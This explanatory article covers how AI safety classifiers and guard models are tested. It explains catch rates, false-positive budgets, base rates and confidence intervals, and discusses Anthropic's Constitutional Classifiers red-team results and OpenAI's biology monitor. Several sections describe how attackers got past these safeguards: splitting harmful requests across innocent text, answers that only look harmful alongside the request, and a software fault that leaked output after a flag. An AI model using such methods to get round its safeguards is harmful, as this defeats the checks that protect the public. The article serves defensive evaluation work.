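# How AI safety classifiers are tested before they are trusted: required catch rates, false-positive limits and re-testing after changes

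## What is being tested, and the arithmetic of catches and false alarms

A safety classifier is an automated detector that labels a request, an answer or a planned action as acceptable or not. Companies that run AI chatbots or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) use classifiers as a second safeguard, in addition to training the main model to refuse harmful requests. Many classifiers are themselves language models trained or prompted for the job, and these are called guard models. A judge is similar, but it grades another model's outputs in a safety test and doesn't block anything in live use.

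A safety classifier can let a harmful item through or flag a harmless one, and the easiest way to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Testing a classifier means measuring both error rates on labelled examples before an operator relies on it, then running the full test again and comparing the results after every change.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), sorts detectors by whether they act before the request reaches the model, while the model computes its answer, or after the model has answered but before the user receives the answer. When a detector blocks, the user receives a stock refusal instead. With agents, the harm may come from an action the system is about to take, and the service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also covers the arguments a model passes to its tools.

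What a detector is tested on depends on where it is placed. When the main model declines a harmful request, a detector that checks requests should flag the request, but one that checks answers should let the refusal pass. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, therefore scores the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the final answer separately.

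Attacking the whole system and counting refusals does not measure the detector alone, because the main model also refuses requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared protected systems with similar refusal rates. The guard model produced nearly all of the refusals in one system and none in another, where the harmful requests arrived as images and the guard accepts only text. The main model did all the refusing in that second system. The detector needs its own test in practice because the operator may later swap in a more compliant main model, and a text-only guard would not stop the harmful image requests that the new model accepts.

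### From a score to a decision

Most detectors first give an item a score, then flag it if the score is above a set threshold. The OpenAI service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only the first category. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so each threshold has its own catch rate and false-alarm rate.

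One common way to set the threshold starts from the false alarms. The operator decides on a false-positive budget, the highest share of harmless items that the detector may flag, by weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a miss. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rest of the procedure as a formula. Given a set C of harmless prompts, a score s(x) for each prompt x and a budget α, the threshold is

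τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C.

With 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, this puts the threshold just below the ten highest scores.

A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change its catch rate. One detector in that study, MTK, compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on stored examples. On Meta's Llama-2 model, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. A report that gave only the catch rate could have used either figure.

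Published evaluations often omit the threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve for each category, ranging from 0.637 to 0.950. This measure summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it helps developers compare two detectors on the same data but doesn't tell them how many harmless messages the service will flag at the threshold they use. AUROC, a more common summary, has the same limitation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Tehabsim and colleagues found average AUROCs as high as 0.962 among detectors that use a model's internal signals, but with the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of those detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over attack families.

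### The error measures, on one set of results

All the basic measures come from a single table of counts, the confusion matrix. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available guard models on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. The model with the highest overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, handled 82.0% of the harmful prompts and 91.2% of the harmless ones correctly, which works out at these counts:

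| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 767 (true positives) | 168 (false negatives) | 935 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 465 (true negatives) | 510 |
| Total | 812 | 633 | 1,445 |

(Young's breakdown by source lists 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total, so the counts serve better as an illustration than as a verdict on the model.) The measures follow by division:

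| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (recall, true-positive rate, sensitivity) | share of harmful items flagged | 767 / 935 | 82.0% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | share of harmful items let through | 168 / 935 | 18.0% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items flagged | 45 / 510 | 8.8% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 767 / 812 | 94.5% |
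| Accuracy | share of all items labelled correctly | 1,232 / 1,445 | 85.3% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and catch rate | 2 × 767 / (2 × 767 + 45 + 168) | 87.8% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | 935 / 1,445 | 64.7% |

Names vary from one paper to the next. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call the miss rate the "pass guardrail rate".

The catch rate and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the matrix, so doubling the number of harmless prompts, with the same mix of material, would change neither. Precision, accuracy and F1 combine the rows, so they depend on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. Nearly two thirds of the prompts in this test were harmful. No ordinary chatbot receives such a high proportion, so the 94.5% precision does not apply to one.

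### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful (a base rate of 0.01%), and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests.

| False-positive rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5 | about 500 | about 16% |

A false-positive rate of half a per cent sounds strict, and it still produces some fifty false flags for every true one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, with p for the base rate:

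precision = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the first row of the table, raising the catch rate to 100% would increase precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would multiply precision by more than eight.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime by released defendants, uses the likelihood ratio to determine how good a classifier must be for half of its flags to be right. This ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate, or how many times more likely the tool is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. At a base rate of 1%, a precision of 50% requires a ratio of at least 99. At the example's base rate of 0.01%, it requires at least 9,999, and the classifier in the first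 row has a ratio of 190. With a catch rate of 95%, the operator would need a false-positive rate just under 0.01% to reach 9,999.

The guard model in Young's test would do far worse on such traffic. With a false-positive rate of 8.8%, it would flag about 88,000 harmless requests a day while catching 82 harmful ones, a precision below 0.1%. That projection is probably too pessimistic, since some of the harmless prompts in the test were written to resemble harmful ones, but the drop from the test's 94.5% precision comes mostly from the lower base rate of harmful requests.

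Accuracy is an even worse measure here. A classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 99.99% of the million requests. The classifier that catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, is right about only 99.5%, so it would rank lower on accuracy than the one that catches nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about detectors used on agents: when most records are harmless, the many easy correct verdicts keep accuracy high even when the detector misses real risks.

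The base rate is usually a guess, and precision depends on it. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the classifier in the first row would have a precision of about 16% without any improvement. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against scams that use synthetic media, recommends stating precision for a range of plausible base rates. It adds that an operator can raise the effective base rate by checking only the decisions where an attacker would gain from succeeding. How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. Wrongly refusing 5,000 users is a serious problem, but sending 5,000 items to a slower second check may be acceptable.

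### The test collection

Catch rates and false-positive rates describe how a classifier performed on a particular set of test items. A useful test set has at least four kinds of material, because none of them can replace the others.

Known attacks form the core of the tests. A hostile corpus is a labelled collection of harmful items, including disguised ones, that the classifier should flag. The operator can set a must-flag rate for the corpus, which is the lowest acceptable catch rate. Testing on the corpus shows whether the classifier catches the kinds of attack its makers already know about, and whether it still does after an update. However, an average catch rate can hide a type of attack that the classifier mostly misses. On Meta's Llama-3 model, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an average catch rate of 74.2% for MTK across twelve attack families, but only 0.2% for one of them. The operator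 may therefore set a must-flag rate for each category separately.

A held-out set, which the developers cannot tune against, should include kinds of attack they have not seen. The usual shortcut is to shuffle all the data and set aside a random portion, but this can inflate a classifier's score. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.997 on test items drawn from the same datasets as its training items, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld one entire dataset at a time and tested on that.

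This happens because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that revealed a prompt's source also revealed its correct label. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning that harmless prompts look like office email, but that doesn't help against an attack written in the same style. Withholding whole datasets from training is a better test, but the attacks in them are still known and public, and the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

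Hard benign items test for false alarms. They are acceptable items that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to prevent a crime or an innocent sentence containing words typical of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for instructions hidden in an AI system's input, pairs one set of attacks with harmless prompts in attack-like wording, because these expose detectors that respond to vocabulary alone. A separate test set in the study leaves the lookalikes out. Both kinds of test set are needed, because the false-positive rate on lookalikes shows where the classifier draws the line between harmful and acceptable items but tends to overstate the rate on everyday requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises against using the lookalike rate in a precision estimate without adjustment.

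Measuring a classifier's everyday false-positive rate requires a sample of ordinary traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of several detectors on a curated set of tidy instructions, with a false-positive limit of 5%, and then ran the detectors on prompts that real users had typed. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model it was attached to. Some deviation from 5% was expected because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, but the researchers estimated that chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, and thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts did better.

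Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought false alarms back down to about 5%, but it also cut the average catch rate on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier catch rate was high largely because the threshold was so low that it flagged nearly a quarter of harmless real-user prompts.

Length can cause the same trouble as style. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small detectors that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Detectors trained on short inputs did not generalize to the very long ones found in live traffic, and a test made up of short prompts would have missed the problem. Ordinary traffic cannot supply a catch rate, however, because at the example's base rate, 10,000 randomly chosen requests would contain only one harmful item on average.

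Developers have to set the threshold and run the final test on separate data. If a developer picks the threshold so that exactly 5% of a given set is flagged, the false-positive rate measured on that set will be 5% however good or bad the classifier is. A developer who looks at the test results, adjusts the classifier and tests again on the same items has also begun to fit the classifier to those items, even if none of them were in the training data. Tehabsim and colleagues kept their threshold-setting and evaluation sets separate and removed duplicates across them. An operator who retests a classifier many times also needs fresh items now and then, because each round of adjustments makes the test less independent.

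### How many items a claim needs

A rate measured on one sample would be somewhat different on another. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a chosen share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the 767 catches out of 935 above, the 95% interval is roughly 79.5% to 84.5%.

Even a perfect score needs a confidence interval. Suppose a classifier catches only 95% of a certain kind of attack. It has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 independent examples in a row, and a 5.1% chance of catching 58. By the customary 5% standard, 59 is therefore the smallest number of examples that can support the claim "at least 95% caught" at 95% confidence, provided the classifier misses none. Supporting "at least 99% caught" takes 299 examples without a miss, and "at least 99.9%" takes 2,995.

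Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the rule for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. With n independent cases and no events, the upper limit p on the true rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = α,

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Factory inspectors use the same arithmetic: Quality Digest gives the figure of 59 for goods without a defect, and Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* the figure of 299. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n. After 300 catches and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

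A single miss increases the number of test items needed to support a claim. With one miss, "at least 95%" takes 93 items instead of 59, and "at least 99%" takes 473 instead of 299. If a tester runs 59 items, sees one miss, repairs the classifier for that item and then reports no misses on the same 59, the second result does not support the "at least 95%" claim.

These numbers matter most for small categories. Several attack categories in Young's test had ten prompts each. If a guard model had caught all ten in one category, the result would have shown only that its true catch rate was at least 74%. Carter and Woolson repeat an old warning from the statistics of diagnostic tests that finding no false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic.

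The rule also applies to false alarms, where samples are often too small. Showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 harmless items with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. Evaluation sets of around 500 harmless prompts are common; Tehabsim and colleagues used that many from each of two real-user sources. On such a set, a classifier with a true rate of 0.5% would produce two or three false flags on average, and about one time in twelve it would produce none. A test of this size can detect a rate of 10%, but it can hardly distinguish between the two rates in the base-rate example, a difference of 4,500 wrongly flagged requests a day.

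This arithmetic assumes that test items are independent, but often they aren't. A collection of 300 hostile prompts can be made by rewording 30 harmful requests ten times each. If the classifier always treats the ten versions alike, the collection holds only 30 observations, and a perfect score supports a miss rate below about 10%, not below 1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction used in the social sciences, clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how closely the results within a group agree. The interval stays the same if those results are unrelated, and widens until each group counts as a single observation if they always match. Running the same prompt repeatedly is the extreme case, because it measures only how consistent the classifier's verdict is on that prompt.

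Whether two items are independent also depends on the claim being tested. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the prompts in one public attack set all shared a single underlying request, so they built a replacement with 850 different requests in the same disguise. On Llama-3, the detector MTK caught 0.7% of the disguised requests and 96.9% of the same requests without the disguise. Since the disguise almost entirely determined the outcome, the 850 items are good evidence of how well MTK detects that disguise across many subjects, but they are close to a single observation about how well it would detect a new one.

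NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in its guidance AI 800-3 between accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. The two need different estimates of uncertainty. If a classifier gives the same verdict every time, the statement that it flagged 98% of a test corpus can be exact and need no error bar. Claiming that it flags 98% of similar attacks requires an interval, as well as an argument, which no formula can provide, that the corpus resembles future attacks.

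### Complaints and silence

The two kinds of error differ in who notices them. A person whose harmless request is refused knows at once that something has gone wrong, and may say so. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, adharbertwork complained that the moderation model flagged too much even after attempts to make it less sensitive. Within a few posts, another developer had replied that the new model's scores ran on a different scale, so old thresholds no longer applied.

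A miss seldom produces anything of the kind. The person who sent the harmful request has no reason to report that it worked, and in the operator's records it looks like any other request the classifier let through. In the base-rate example, each day's five misses are among about 995,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer reading those at random would find, on average, about one miss per 200,000 requests. If the main model refuses the request on its own, the miss also causes no harm that might have drawn attention to it.

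An absence of reported misses is therefore weak evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, the investigators looked. In the rule of three, n includes only cases that someone has checked, so a million requests that nobody has examined for harm add nothing to n, even if nobody has complained about a miss.

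The imbalance can also loosen thresholds over time, because an operator who adjusts them in response to user feedback will hear many reasons to make the classifier more lenient and very few to make it stricter. Each adjustment can look like an improvement, since complaints fall and no new problem appears. Some misses come to light when a victim or a journalist reports the damage, but by then the classifier may have been letting similar requests through for months.

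## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a refusal limit on live traffic and a paid red team

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published tests of two generations of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judged both mainly by how much live traffic they refused and whether a paid red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, could get past them.

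Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first generation of classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that draws detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reason that an untrained person attempting a long technical process needs help at most of the steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a single leaked answer is much less dangerous than a method that works on nearly every question.

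### Training from a written list

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are forbidden and allowed. For example, the chemical-weapons version forbids help with producing listed chemical agents but allows school chemistry and facts about common medicines. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The developers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them in known ways, then trained two classifiers on the results and a pool of harmless material.

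One classifier checks the request. The other scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the main model writes it, and the system stops the answer if a score exceeds the threshold.

Training with the allowed list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that has learned to tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry can use a stricter threshold without flagging too many harmless requests.

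### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues set the false-positive limits, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-message queries, and the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for wrongful refusals, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

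The attack set combined ten questions about chemical weapons with known jailbreak methods and text transformations. The researchers removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training, since blocking those would prove little. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the test used 10,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them alone and over 95% with the classifiers. The set included 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from the classifiers' training data.

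The 10,000 prompts are based on only ten questions, so the test covers few subjects, though it disguises them in many ways. The researchers also chose the thresholds to maximise catches on their jailbreak dataset. This may have inflated the result slightly, but adjusting two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting to thousands of prompts.

A classifier that stops an answer midway can also act too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the point where the classifier flagged it and found that 117 attempts, or 1.17%, had already produced harmful text.

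### The paid red team and the public challenge

The red team attacked an earlier prototype with much stricter classifiers, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic recruited the attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions.

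A language model graded the answers against a rubric, a list of key facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions. Nine contained more than six, but none contained more than five when an answer had to match the unguarded model's full detail.

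Many of the high-scoring answers earned points for length or general technical content and were less useful than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

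A week-long public challenge in February 2025, by contrast, produced a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a system guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with the universal jailbreak. Attackers could use an automated grader repeatedly, whereas most bounty hunters had been allowed one retry per report. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in live use it could have patched them once it noticed an attack.

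The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run.

### What the first system cost its users

The version from the automated test raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations. It also required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because adding a classifier to a finished answer can only add refusals. If all 19 were new blocks, the 95% interval for the added rate runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%, which excludes zero.

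The 0.38% figure also covers chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method to train classifiers on the red-team prototype's wider set of rules, the refusal rate on live traffic was about 1.74%. The refusal rate with protection against all four kinds of weapon would therefore be several times higher than 0.38%.

The classifiers blocked people who asked about chemistry more often than the average user. They blocked 3.4% of a sample of chemistry-related WildChat queries, on top of the 3.6% that the main model had refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. An average over all traffic barely reflects these higher rates because few conversations resemble advanced chemistry.

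### Judging the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that got past the first design. In one, the attacker spreads a harmful request across innocent-looking material, so the request classifier misses it. In the other, the model writes an answer that looks harmless unless it is read with the request, which the answer classifier never receives.

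Their exchange classifier checks the request, then keeps checking the answer in the context of the request as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing request classifier already worked well in this role. But it takes 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair because a larger model now processes every answer.

The old and new designs both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which makes the comparison fairer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little under half the rate.

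Those counts are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each query were an independent try, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The case for the new design depends as much on its mechanism, which fills a known gap, as on the counts.

### The cascade and its arithmetic

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper one in front of it. The cheap classifier screens all traffic and can't refuse anything. It passes suspicious exchanges up to the expensive classifier, which makes the decision. The overall rates are products:

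catch rate = c₁ × c₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here c₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that stage one sends to stage two, and c₂ is the share of those exchanges that stage two flags. For harmless exchanges, f₁ and f₂ are the corresponding shares. Suppose stage one sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and stage two flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 93.1% of all harmful exchanges and wrongly refuses 0.05% of all harmless ones.

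Stage one can therefore tolerate many false alarms but very few misses, because no later stage can catch an attack that it misses. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks, and about 10% of traffic went to stage two.

The formulas hold only if a tester measures c₂ and f₂ on the exchanges that stage one sends to stage two. Multiplying the classifiers' standalone rates can give the wrong answer. In this cascade, stage two alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. If stage one sent it a random tenth of harmless conversations, the cascade would flag 0.01% of them. If stage one sent it every harmless conversation that stage two wrongly flags, which is more plausible when the two classifiers have similar training, the cascade would flag the full 0.1%. Overlap in missed attacks helps, because the cascade misses fewer in total when both stages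 miss the same attacks than when they miss different ones.

Stage one uses a smaller model that needs about a third as much compute as stage two. Stage one runs on all traffic and stage two on a tenth of it, so together they use about 43% of the compute stage two would need to handle everything. With newer models and software improvements as well, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Stage one accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, so any further large saving had to come from there.

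### What a linear probe adds

A linear probe gets most of its computation free. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. They also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to trigger a refusal.

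On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, from people whose attacks were not in the training data, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks and nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone or averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it doesn't remove the burden that the first system placed on chemists.

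The final system uses a probe as its first stage. When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the separate classifier's score (45%).

### The published results

Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They compare four systems, including a rebuilt version of the first generation, and measure how much computation each system uses relative to that version.

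| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

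The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The researchers measured its 0.05% refusal rate by running it for a month alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, which therefore refused roughly one in 110 of the exchanges it received. A different abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the conference's website, gives a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate because it treats the two-stage cascade as the final system.

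Anthropic's summary of the new system describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different classifiers, rules, models and periods. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt first-generation design, which refused 0.073% in live use. The final system also refuses more than the cascade it replaced, and its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

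It is less certain that the system is also harder to break. Its rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is lower than the first design's 13 in 695,000, but by the same rough calculation as before, equally vulnerable systems would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. The three newer systems combined give stronger evidence of an improvement over the first design. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that equally vulnerable systems would produce about one time in twenty.

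But for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics.

### What a refusal rate can establish

The 0.05% is a share of all live traffic, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. If p is the base rate of harmful requests, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then

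refusal rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

When harmful requests are very rare, the first term is close to zero, so the refusal rate is close to f. With one harmful request in 10,000 and a catch rate of 95%, a refusal rate of 0.05% implies a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. If one request in 2,000 were harmful and the classifier caught nearly all of them, the same refusal rate would mean almost no false positives.

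In either case the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%, so the figure works well as an upper limit, and an operator can check it without labelling any traffic. But it is a poor guide to whether a new version is better, because the refusal rate falls both when a classifier makes fewer false alarms and when it misses more attacks. A limit on live refusals is therefore safe only alongside a separate test of how many attacks the classifier catches.

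### What "no universal jailbreak" can establish

No attack on the final system drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, defined as at least half the undefended model's rubric score on each question. An attack that reached that level on only seven questions would not count as universal, and an attack that answered one question would not even count as a high-risk vulnerability.

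Testing for universal jailbreaks suits the danger Anthropic has in mind, which takes many steps to carry out. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at each step with full help. With the partial help their best red-teamer obtained, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and they estimate that the chance of finishing all 50 steps falls by about five orders of magnitude. The model treats the steps as independent, though, and real people can retry a failed step or look elsewhere for the missing information. A universal-jailbreak test would be the wrong measure for a harm that needs only one good answer.

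Disguising a request or an answer often makes the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Cunningham and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4's accuracy fall from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Some of what gets past a classifier is therefore of little use to the attacker. Grading the answers also measures this loss of quality, which a catch rate leaves out.

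These results don't give a catch rate. The figure of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries can't be converted into a catch rate of 99.9995%, because the queries include drafts, failed experiments and near-repeats, while only methods that succeeded on at least six questions count as vulnerabilities. Many individual harmful answers could get through without changing either number.

### Hours of effort and the choice of attacker

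The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Hours measure the effort an attack takes, but they can't replace the sample size in a confidence interval, because ten hours spent refining one idea are not ten independent cases. An hour of a skilled attacker's work also tests the system more than an hour of a beginner's.

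Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first red team worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated with 69 participants' own reports of their time.

The outcomes show that total hours of red teaming are weak evidence of a system's robustness. The strict prototype withstood those 4,720 hours, while the system in the public challenge was broken within about 3,700. The two-stage cascade shows this more clearly because the system stayed the same and only the attackers changed. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. Had Anthropic relied on the bounty result alone, it would have overestimated the cascade's strength.

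### Why a fixed corpus isn't enough

A fixed corpus contains attacks written before the classifier being tested existed, or at least by people who hadn't seen how it responds. A persistent human attacker learns from each refusal and concentrates on whatever seems weakest. Testing on the corpus estimates how often the classifier catches known kinds of attack, while the attacker looks for a kind it misses, so the two results can differ widely without either being wrong.

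*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in an AI system's input), comparing the best fixed attack on each with the best adaptive attack. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model, and 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks on another. Some defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the difference between fixed and adaptive results is more informative than the rates themselves.

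Automated attackers can adapt too, but they still miss attacks that people find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% and human red-teamers succeeded in all of them. The human result counted a scenario as a success if anyone in the group succeeded, but a public service also faces many attackers, and a method that one person finds can spread to others.

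Human attackers also test parts of the system that a corpus of prompts may never reach. The first red team exposed the software fault that let text through after a flag and the weakness of the rubric, neither of which was a classifier error. Cunningham and colleagues later found more software bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the complete system as users will receive it.

A developer can run a fixed corpus overnight on every new version and compare the scores, which is not possible with a red team. Saving the red team's attacks for later tests combines some of the benefits of both, and Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 7,000 exchanges on which they compared their probes this way. However, saved attacks no longer adapt. The people who wrote them were looking for gaps in older classifiers, and a new classifier may have different gaps that only new attacks would find.

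## OpenAI's biology monitors: catch rates published in system cards

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it releases alongside new models, include catch rates for the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The April 2025 figure comes from a fixed set of saved red-team attacks.

### A replay of 309 conversations

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for biological and chemical risk, a language model that reasons about a conversation and can block the answer. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risks and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated the monitor's response to each one, it missed 4, a catch rate of 98.7%.

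The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 96.7% to 99.6%, so the monitor could miss as few as one unsafe conversation in 280 or as many as one in 30. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because red-teamers tend to reuse an approach that works, and OpenAI doesn't report how many people or methods produced the test set.

OpenAI notes that the replay does not simulate attackers who try a new strategy after a block. At the measured miss rate, an attacker who makes 54 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one through, and one who learns from each block should need fewer. OpenAI relied on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt.

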